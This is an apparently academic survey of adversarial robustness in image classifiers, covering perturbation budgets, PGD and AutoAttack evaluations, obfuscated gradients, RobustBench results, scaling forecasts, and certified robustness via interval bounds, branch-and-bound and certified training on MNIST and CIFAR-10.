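The detector catches nearly all AutoAttack images at 8/255, though it also rejects 8% of genuine photographs. At 2/255 it is much less reliable, while the attack still fools the undefended network on 94% of images. Lorenz and colleagues also tried DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which look for a small change instead of using the whole budget. Both attacks fooled the network on every image, and the detector missed 53% and 43% of them respectively, which is close to guessing. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would therefore have better options than AutoAttack at 8/255.

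That is a fair point about realistic attackers, but it doesn't settle whether 8/255 is a good budget for testing classifiers, partly because a program can detect a faint regular texture that a person would never notice. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, presents AutoAttack changes to CIFAR-10 images that are not obvious to the eye, although the frequencies of the changed images differ systematically from those of clean images.

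Robust accuracy measures whether a classifier still correctly labels images that a person would recognise. If it labels a horse as a truck, it has made an error even if a separate detector flags the image. Rejecting the image prevents harm in some applications, but the system still hasn't recognised the horse.

The near-perfect detection rate also depends on the attacker ignoring the detector. Lorenz's team trained the detector on examples of each attack and tested it on more examples of the same attack, and none of the attacks tried to fool the detector as well as the network. Carlini and Wagner had bypassed ten detection methods in 2017. The rate also depends on the target network, which had no defence. Attacks on adversarially trained networks such as Bartoldson's tend to alter the visible object, and the detection rates above may not hold for those images.

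The objection still influences how researchers run their tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites it as one reason for measuring robustness mainly with the fast gradient sign method and PGD instead of AutoAttack. The other, better reason is that AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare. Switching attacks does not make the images harder to detect, since in Lorenz and colleagues' own test on CIFAR-10, the detector in the table also caught every image from the fast gradient sign method and PGD. Weaker attacks do spread the models' scores out, but partly by missing errors that AutoAttack would find.

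### The same ε on larger images

An ℓ∞ budget applies to each value separately, so its effect depends on the size of the image. Images from ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, are commonly input at 224×224 pixels. A colour image of that size has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can shift a linear classifier's weighted sum by up to $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average weight magnitude. This maximum stays the same as $n$ grows if $m$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but under common ways of setting a network's starting weights, $m$ shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The maximum shift then grows in proportion to $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, so doubling the side length of a square image would help the attacker as much as doubling the budget.

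Lorenz and colleagues' results on photographs of celebrities fit this pattern surprisingly well. They trained networks to recognise hair colour from the same collection at three sizes and attacked each with AutoAttack. The table gives the share of images on which the attack succeeded:

| ε budget | 32×32 pixels | 64×64 pixels | 128×128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 11% | 28% | 62% |
| 1/255 | 28% | 70% | 98% |
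| 2/255 | 68% | 99% | 100% |

An attack at 1/255 on the smallest images succeeds as often as one at 0.5/255 on images twice as wide. Similarly, attacks succeed 68% of the time at 2/255 on the smallest images, 70% at 1/255 on the middle size, and 62% at 0.5/255 on the largest. These results are for undefended networks on a single four-class task, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere, but the same ε will generally be a harder test on larger photographs than on CIFAR-10.

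At the same budget, an attack on a larger image can be both more likely to succeed and easier to detect. At 8/255, a version of the detector that reads the network's internal signals missed about 10% of the attacked faces at 32×32 pixels and none at the two larger sizes.

RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet, half its CIFAR-10 budget, and applies it to every model regardless of input size. An appendix to *RobustBench* (2020) justifies this by noting that the ℓ∞ limit applies to each value independently, and it treats input size as a design choice like the network's architecture. The rule is simple, but it lets the attacker change more values when a model takes larger images. The smaller budget also doesn't make ImageNet an easier test than CIFAR-10. If the pattern from the faces held up to 224×224 pixels, which nobody has shown, 4/255 on ImageNet would be about as severe as 28/255 on CIFAR-10.

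## Empirical robust accuracy: what attacks on the test set measure

Empirical robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the classifier, and a weak attack makes any classifier look more robust than it is.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD applies the fast gradient sign method many times in small steps. It starts at a random point in the ball around the original image $x$. At each step it moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, then returns to the ball:

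$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The projection Π finds the nearest point in the ball. An ℓ∞ ball limits each value separately, so projecting an image $z$ only means clipping its values one by one:

$$\Pi(z)_i = \min\left(\max(z_i,\ x_i - \epsilon,\ 0),\ x_i + \epsilon,\ 1\right)$$

Suppose a CIFAR-10 value was originally 128 and the attack has raised it to 135. With a step of 2 and a budget of 8, the next step takes it to 137 and the projection brings it back to 136.

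Running PGD requires choosing the number of steps, the step size and the number of random starts. The table shows how much these choices affected the scores that Mądry and colleagues reported for their two adversarially trained networks. The last row comes from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which reports AutoAttack results for the public versions of the networks. Those versions have slightly lower clean accuracy, 98.5% and 87.1%.

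| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 89.3% | – |
| AutoAttack | 88.5% | 44.0% |

Mądry's team restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many images that were far apart in the ball but had nearly the same loss. From this the team conjectured that PGD comes close to the best any attack can do using gradients alone, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

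They tested the conjecture by inviting the public to attack both networks, in the MNIST contest of 2017 and a companion contest for CIFAR-10. It held up well, as years of entries lowered the MNIST score by only about a point from the 89.3% in the table. *RobustBench* reports that the best attack on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in 2021 led the second by 0.03 percentage points and the second led the third by 0.04, gaps of three and four images in 10,000. It also warns that some attacks may by then have been overfitted to these much-used networks. The conjecture turned out to be badly wrong for many other networks.

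### Misleading gradients

A successful attack produces an altered image that anyone can check to confirm the error. An attack can fail either because the ℓ∞ ball around the original image contains no error or because the attack missed one, and empirical robust accuracy counts the image as robust in both cases. PGD uses the gradient to search for errors, so a defence can raise its score just by making the gradient useless.

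In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed, without proof, that they could withstand an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, and the paper presents attacks that get around these.

Rounding every pixel to black or white is a simple example. It makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so PGD never leaves its starting point and the measured robust accuracy is close to clean accuracy, even if an attacker could cause many digits to be misclassified by flipping grey edge pixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls such gradients "shattered". The usual remedy is to keep the rounding when computing the network's output but treat it as the identity function when computing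 the gradient, which gives the attack a rough direction to follow.

Randomness can also hide the gradient. If a defence alters the image at random before classifying it, each gradient points in a somewhat different direction, so the attack's successive steps partly cancel. Attackers respond by averaging many gradients at the same point. Croce and Hein averaged twenty per step and cut one randomised defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

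A network can hide its gradient even without any special component, if its scores are large. Classifiers usually turn a score $z_i$ for each class into a probability $p_i$, and the standard loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is almost certain, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so the whole expression is close to 0. Suppose the correct class scores 2 points higher than the only other plausible class, which then has a probability of about 12%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the labels, but it widens the gap to 200 points and reduces that probability to about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, although the classifier is exactly as fragile as before.

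Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network with this problem. It classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. An improved version of PGD using cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.7%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 40.2%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant also made ordinary PGD much more effective.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove the choices that make PGD results hard to compare. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

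- **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. The first steps are twice ε, long enough to cross the ball. At set points in a run of 100 steps (after 22, 41, 57 and so on) the program halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and resumes from the best image found so far.
- **Targeted APGD** uses the same search with a different loss, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, those are all the wrong classes.
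- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that reaches a given wrong class, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the network's output scores, so misleading gradients do not affect it. It may query the network 5,000 times per image.

The loss in the targeted attack avoids the problem of large scores. Its simpler, untargeted form is the difference of logits ratio,

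$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss does not change. On 43 networks, the new loss mattered much more than the new step size. Ordinary PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.8% at its best setting. The automatic step size reduced this to 54.0%, and replacing cross-entropy with DLR reduced it further to 48.5%.

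An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, so AutoAttack runs them one after another, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. This saves computation without changing the score. An image that survives all four attacks takes up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries, while one that the first attack breaks takes at most 100 steps. A demonstration on *RobustBench*'s software page runs two of the attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network labels 46 correctly, the first attack breaks 19 of those, and the second breaks one of the remaining 27. This leaves 26 of the 50 images (52%) correctly classified, compared with 58% after plain PGD.

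The later attacks add little on many CIFAR-10 networks. For one strong network from 2019, targeted APGD alone left 59.54% accuracy and all four attacks together left 59.53%, a difference of one image. The later attacks are still useful because each attack occasionally fails badly. One network kept 89.5% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy and 0% against targeted APGD. Across all the networks, Square Attack left accuracy up to 70 points higher than the best attack did, and even targeted APGD sometimes left it almost 12 points higher.

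Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The exception differed by 0.03 points from its reported figure, and its designers had tested it using PGD with 180 random starts. For thirteen networks, accuracy was more than ten points lower than reported. One of the largest drops was from 66.9% to 26.9%, which is below the 44.0% of Mądry's older network.

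Researchers still treat AutoAttack as the standard test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes it that way. But papers that name AutoAttack have not always run the whole procedure on the whole test set. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports results on 1,024 images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images and leaves out FAB, and its scores are about half a point higher than RobustBench's for the same networks. The choice of images is a more likely explanation for the difference than the omission of FAB, which rarely breaks an image that the other attacks miss on strong networks. Either way, those scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

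### Attacks built for one defence

A defence can defeat a fixed set of attacks without being robust. The alternative is an adaptive attack, which researchers design after studying how a particular defence works.

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation by its own designers, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues checked whether these evaluations were good enough in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and read the papers and code for reasons the original attacks might have failed. They then built new attacks that substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, and found that most of the defences added no robustness.

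The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced, usually plain gradient descent with a better loss. In several of the original evaluations, even the image with the highest loss could have been one that the network still labelled correctly, so a perfect search could have failed. Other evaluations reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

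Thirteen out of thirteen is strong evidence that a designer's failure to break their own defence is little reason to trust it, even when they have tried in good faith. It is not an estimate of how often ℓ∞ results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are wrong, because the sample was not random and the claims covered several kinds of perturbation budget.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, shows how far measured robust accuracy can fall as attacks improve. It keeps only the $k$ largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is little help in finding errors. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In Croce and Hein's tests, FAB found no adversarial examples, the best gradient-based attack reduced accuracy to 32.3%, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced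 it to 20.4%. All four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%. RobustBench's organisers then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one and got 7.4%, and the true figure could be lower still.

Random search beating a gradient-based attack is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients, because gradients should give the attacker an advantage. Researchers often check for five such signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of the five and still owe its measured robustness to obfuscated gradients.

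### RobustBench

RobustBench combines the two approaches. Its organisers run AutoAttack on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for every network, and also accept results from stronger attacks. To keep the standard test reliable, they admit only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the image is not zero in general, which excludes classifiers that round their input.
- The same image always produces the same output, which excludes randomised defences.
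- The classifier does not run an optimisation procedure each time it labels an image, because computing gradients through one is difficult or very expensive.

The organisers argue that defences outside these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded defences. For now, the ranking would omit even a good randomised defence, so the top score is the best only among the classifiers that the rules allow.

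Each entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, so that the organisers can repeat the evaluation. They mark a result as unverified if they have not been able to check it. If another attack finds a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, they list that figure in a separate column. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. When the paper appeared in 2021, k-Winners-Take-All was the only entry that had triggered this warning.

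For the strongest networks, the extra attacks have usually made little difference. In a late-2020 copy of the leaderboard from RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, the top network's robust accuracy is 65.87% under its designers' own attack and 65.88% under AutoAttack, a difference of one image. This agreement is some evidence that the figure is accurate, but the attacks share many ideas and could miss the same adversarial examples. At the bottom of the same list, four published defences score between 0% and 1.4%.

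### Why there is no MNIST leaderboard

RobustBench ranks networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. Its organisers do not explain in the main text of their paper why they left out MNIST. They could have included it, since Croce and Hein had already tested nine MNIST networks at ε = 0.3. Those results suggest some reasons for leaving it out.

The best of the nine networks scored 93.96% under AutoAttack. Its designers had trained it so that its robustness could be proved, and had proved that its true robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, so no attack could have lowered the score by more than 0.64 points. This comparison is the best available check on AutoAttack, though it covers only one network, which was built to be easy to analyse.

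AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks also work less well on MNIST. Square Attack beat the best of them on eight of the nine networks, by 0.6 to 5.6 points, so RobustBench's warning would probably have appeared next to nearly every entry. This is probably because MNIST networks learn brightness thresholds, as Mądry's did, and the zero gradient below a threshold stops PGD but not a random search like Square Attack.

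The perturbation budget of 0.3 is a more serious problem. A classifier that always agreed with people could reach only 79% to 86% at that budget. Scores of 94% exceed this limit, so a leaderboard would have ranked networks partly by how consistently they kept wrong labels under attack. The experiments behind the limit appeared in 2019 and 2020, while RobustBench was being developed, but nothing in the paper indicates that they influenced the decision.

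### The record at 8/255

The network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 has the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it as first on RobustBench in June 2026. The second-best network in RobustBench's model collection, at 73.10%, has the same architecture with a modification added after training.

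The record has risen more slowly over time. The table lists a leading entry from each of several years, starting with Mądry's network. A WideResNet is a residual network with extra-wide layers, and the two numbers in its name are its depth in layers and its width relative to a standard network.

| Year | Architecture | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
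| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The score rose by almost 22 points in the first three years and by 8 in the next four. An ordinary network in the same collection has 94.78% clean accuracy, only about a point more than the best defended network, but scores 0.00% under AutoAttack. All the networks in the table after 2017 used training images beyond the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's own training set. *Initial Query*, a test question on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, includes an older copy of the leaderboard in which the 71.07% network has 50 million additional synthetic images. Bartoldson's team used 300 million images produced by image-generating models and trained on 500 million samples in all, with one real CIFAR-10 image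 for every seven synthetic ones.

Bartoldson and colleagues report that a WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters and an 82-layer version of the same width has 316 million. If the count grows at the same rate per layer, their 94-layer network has about 365 million.

Published claims about the record are often out of date. For example, *Auto-ART* (2026) calls a network with 70.69% robust accuracy the state of the art, though the leading network scores three points higher.

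### The scaling forecast

Bartoldson and colleagues chose the size of their network with the help of scaling laws, formulas that predict how a network's loss falls as its size and training data grow. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, using seven sets of images of different quality. They then fitted

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

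where $L$ is a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked images, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The other letters are constants found by fitting, and α here has nothing to do with PGD's step size. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches $E$. Both $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones, so better images lower the floor as well as speeding up progress towards it.

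Training takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, compared with a common estimate of $6ND$ for language models. The difference comes partly from adversarial training, which runs a ten-step attack on every image before the network learns from it, and partly from the architecture, which applies each weight at many positions in the image. For high-quality images, the fit implies that network size and data should grow at nearly the same rate, so with ten times as much computation, the network should be about 3 times larger and train on 3.3 times as many images.

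The team tested that advice. An earlier record holder had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%. With the same computing budget, they trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and it scored 71.59%. The formula also predicted the losses on two sets of synthetic images that they had left out of the fit. The forecasts therefore worked within the range of their experiments.

The forecast that accuracy levels off near 90% is much harder to test, because testing it would take far more computation than anyone has spent on CIFAR-10. The forecast is also for accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is typically about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack, so the corresponding limit on the leaderboard would be slightly lower.

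Two years later, no model had beaten that score on RobustBench, which fits the prediction that further gains from scale would be slow and require much more computation. This is weak evidence, because the record would also have gone unbroken if nobody had wanted to use more computation on CIFAR-10. A training run ten times larger, with computation divided between model size and data as the formula recommends, would test the prediction properly.

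## Certified accuracy: what proofs on the test set establish

No attack can lower a certified accuracy if its proofs are correct, whereas a better attack could lower the 73.71% that the leading CIFAR-10 network scores under AutoAttack. But the best certified accuracy in a June 2026 comparison at 8/255 is only about 40%, and the network that achieves it misclassifies 45% of the unaltered photographs.

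A classifier computes a score $z$ for each class and picks the class with the highest. To certify an image, a verifier has to show that the correct class $y$ stays ahead of every other class $i$ throughout the ball:

$$\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \big(z_y(x') - z_i(x')\big) > 0 \quad \text{for every } i \neq y$$

Finding this minimum exactly is usually too slow, so most verifiers first compute a lower bound on it. A positive bound completes the proof, but a negative one is inconclusive because the true minimum could still be positive.

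### Interval bounds

The cheapest way to get such a number is interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network can take. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie within $r$ of a centre $\mu$, and the layer multiplies them by weights $W$ and adds constants $b$. Its outputs then lie within $r'$ of $\mu'$, where

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

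and $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, IBP simply applies the function to both ends of the interval.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs and one hidden unit. Adding a second hidden unit shows why the method often fails. Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by

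$$m = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

and an attacker can set each input anywhere from −1 to 1. IBP works through the network layer by layer:

1. Both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ lie between −2 and 2.
2. After the ReLU, both hidden units lie between 0 and 2.
3. The lead $m$ is therefore at least 3 − 2 − 2 = −1.

Since −1 is negative, IBP does not prove that the network is robust, even though it is. The first hidden unit reaches 2 only if $x_2 = 1$, and the second only if $x_2 = -1$, so they cannot both reach 2. The smallest lead an attacker can produce is 1. IBP gives a lower value because it bounds each unit separately, without accounting for their shared inputs. With only the first hidden unit, the bound would have been exact. In deeper networks, the overestimates from one layer enlarge those in the next, and the total error grows exponentially with the number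 of layers.

### Branch-and-bound and timeouts

A verifier can recover the lost information by splitting the problem into cases. A ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, so it only causes trouble when its input can take either sign within the ball. Researchers call such a unit unstable. Both hidden units in the example are unstable, and splitting on their signs gives three cases:

| Case | The lead becomes | Smallest value |
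|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ | $3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$ | $3 - x_1 - x_2$ | 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$ | $3 - 2x_1$ | 1 |

In the last case $x_2$ cancels out, which interval bounds could not capture before the split. The lead is positive in all three cases, which together cover every possible input, so the network is robust.

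This method is called branch-and-bound. The verifier computes a bound, splits on an unstable unit if the bound is too weak, and repeats on each half. The first case above needed no second split because the bound was already good enough. With $k$ unstable units there could be up to $2^k$ cases, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Modern verifiers need fewer splits because they use tighter bounds, which enclose each unstable ReLU between straight lines and so account for how units depend on shared inputs.

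A complete verifier, such as one based on branch-and-bound, could determine whether every image is robust if it had unlimited time, but researchers set a time limit. Mao and colleagues allow 1,000 seconds per image, and even then a full test set can take days. An image on which the verifier runs out of time counts as a failure, just like an image that an attack has broken. Under any other rule, certified accuracy would not be a lower bound on true robust accuracy. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) calls a robust image without a proof a "false negative" of certification.

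Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as the network, although the choice among the best verifiers matters little. When Mao and colleagues compared two of them, MN-BaB and OVAL, on CIFAR-10, their results differed on 15 of the 10,000 images at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255.

The time limit matters much more for networks that have had only adversarial training. MN-BaB failed to certify any of the first ten test images for such networks at any of the four budgets, and Mao and colleagues report the networks' certified accuracy as approximately zero. Ten images are weak evidence for that figure, because a verifier that could certify a quarter of all test images would still fail on all ten of a random sample about 6% of the time. The failures also do not show that the networks are fragile. One of them keeps 72.4% accuracy under AutoAttack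 at 2/255, and how much of that accuracy could be proved is unknown.

### Certified training

To get useful certificates, researchers usually have to train the network with the proof in mind. Ideally they would minimise the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss anywhere in the ball. They can't compute it, but they can enclose it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PGD}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}$$

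Adversarial training minimises the left side, which is the loss on the image that an attack finds. The right side is the loss calculated from IBP's most pessimistic scores.

Early certified training minimised only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Loose interval bounds often produce better networks than tighter ones. Mao and colleagues trained networks with plain interval bounds (IBP) and with CROWN-IBP, which tightens them by adding linear bounds. At 8/255, IBP certified 35.3% of CIFAR-10 images and CROWN-IBP 32.6%, though at 2/255 CROWN-IBP was about a point ahead. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds change more abruptly as the weights change, which makes the loss harder to minimise.

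Training on interval bounds alone keeps the network so simple that it loses much of its clean accuracy. Most current methods therefore combine the two losses. The most direct combination, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\tau)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PGD}} + \tau\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}$$

The best weight depends heavily on the budget. Mao and colleagues chose τ = 0.02 and 0.5 for the two MNIST budgets and 0.01 and 0.5 for the two CIFAR-10 budgets, so the attack loss gets nearly all the weight at the smaller budgets. The average is no longer guaranteed to exceed the worst-case loss, but this does not weaken the certificates, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

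A network trained in this way relies on branch-and-bound for its certificates. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that Mao and colleagues could prove robust at 2/255 with increasingly powerful verifiers:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Proved by IBP | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved by MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP only | 67.49% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

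The mixed method has much higher clean accuracy than pure IBP training, and its certified accuracy is more than eight points higher when measured with the strongest verifier, though it looks useless with the weakest. The small weight on interval bounds matters because it keeps the number of unstable units low. In the MTL-IBP network, only 1.5% to 3.4% of the units are unstable on average, few enough for branch-and-bound to finish on most robust images.

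SABR approximates the worst-case loss by computing interval bounds only for a small box around the perturbed image that an attack finds. TAPS instead uses interval bounds for the early layers and an attack for the later ones, so the overestimate from the bounds and the underestimate from the attack partly cancel out.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network with ordinary adversarial training whose behaviour the new network learns to copy. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, has the student imitate the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. He calls this method CC-Dist. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, have it imitate the teacher's class probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

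$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \tau\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}$$

The first term measures how far the student's probabilities on the attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$ differ from the teacher's on the original. With ordinary labels, the attack loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, so training always favors a larger lead. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives an image an 80% chance of being a horse and a 10% chance of being a deer, the student's ideal lead for "horse" over "deer" is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother. The teacher's robustness also helps a little, since certified accuracy at 8/255 drops from 35.85% to 35.37% when the teacher is an ordinary network.

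### Results at the four budgets

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. Mao and colleagues produced the results for the first five methods, all with the same seven-layer network. Melis and colleagues produced the AD-CERT results and copied the CC-Dist and SortNet results from the papers that introduced those methods. All the methods except SortNet use ReLU networks.

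| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94 / 98.21 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 |
| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 |
| TAPS | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
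| CC-Dist | – | – | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 99.25 / 98.53 | 98.85 / 93.98 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| SortNet | 99.01 / 98.14 | 98.46 / 93.40 | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 |

Certified accuracy on MNIST has little room to improve at a perturbation radius of 0.1. AD-CERT certifies 98.53% of the images, while the same architecture with ordinary training classifies 99.50% of unaltered images correctly. At 0.3, the seven methods with MNIST results certify between 93.4% and 94.0%. A classifier that always agreed with people could not score that high, so some of those proofs must guarantee a label that people would reject.

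Progress is easier to see on CIFAR-10. The best certified accuracies in the table exceed those of Wong and colleagues' best single network from 2018 by 11 points at 2/255 and 19 points at 8/255. Clean accuracy at 8/255 has nearly doubled, to about 54%, but is still far below that of the top network on RobustBench.

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks at all four budgets. It leads the next best in the table by one image on MNIST at 0.1, three images at 0.3, and 48 and 32 images on CIFAR-10, so chance could account for at least the MNIST leads. Melis and colleagues claim in their conclusion to outperform all earlier methods on every benchmark they tried, but in their own results at 8/255, SortNet certifies 455 more images than AD-CERT.

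### Why SortNet leads at only one budget

SortNet ranks near last at 2/255, eight points behind AD-CERT, but leads by almost five points at 8/255. A researcher who tested at only one of these budgets would misjudge how it ranks at the other.

SortNet is a Lipschitz network, which means that its design limits how fast its outputs can change. It builds on units that measure the distance from their inputs to a stored list of values $w$:

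$$u(x) = \max_j |x_j - w_j|$$

If an attacker moves every input by at most ε, this distance changes by at most ε. The same is true of the next layer, whose inputs have also moved by at most ε, and so on up to the class scores. The correct class can therefore lose at most ε while a rival gains at most ε, and an image is certainly robust if

$$z_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x) > 2\epsilon$$

At a radius of 8/255, the correct class needs a lead of about 0.063. Checking this takes one run of the network and a subtraction, so it requires no case splitting and does not time out.

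The drawback is that the limit on how fast outputs can change applies everywhere, whatever the budget. ReLU networks avoid such strong constraints at small budgets. Mao and colleagues found that at the smaller budget on each dataset, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds, because branch-and-bound could compensate for the looseness. Networks trained for the larger budgets had much tighter bounds, which indicates that training had restricted their weights more severely. The ranking plausibly changes at 8/255 because ReLU networks are then under restrictions as severe as SortNet's and perform less well under them. The clean accuracies are consistent with this explanation, as SortNet is 11.5 points behind AD-CERT at 2/255 and about one point ahead at 8/255. The pattern does not hold on MNIST, where SortNet trails AD-CERT at both budgets.

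### Broken, proved and undecided images

Melis and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on their networks, which makes it possible to sort all 10,000 test images by outcome. The counts below follow from the accuracies they report for AD-CERT:

| Outcome | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 75 | 115 | 2,079 | 4,631 |
| Broken by AutoAttack | 70 | 421 | 1,082 | 1,700 |
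| Neither broken nor proved | 2 | 66 | 331 | 85 |
| Proved robust | 9,853 | 9,398 | 6,508 | 3,584 |

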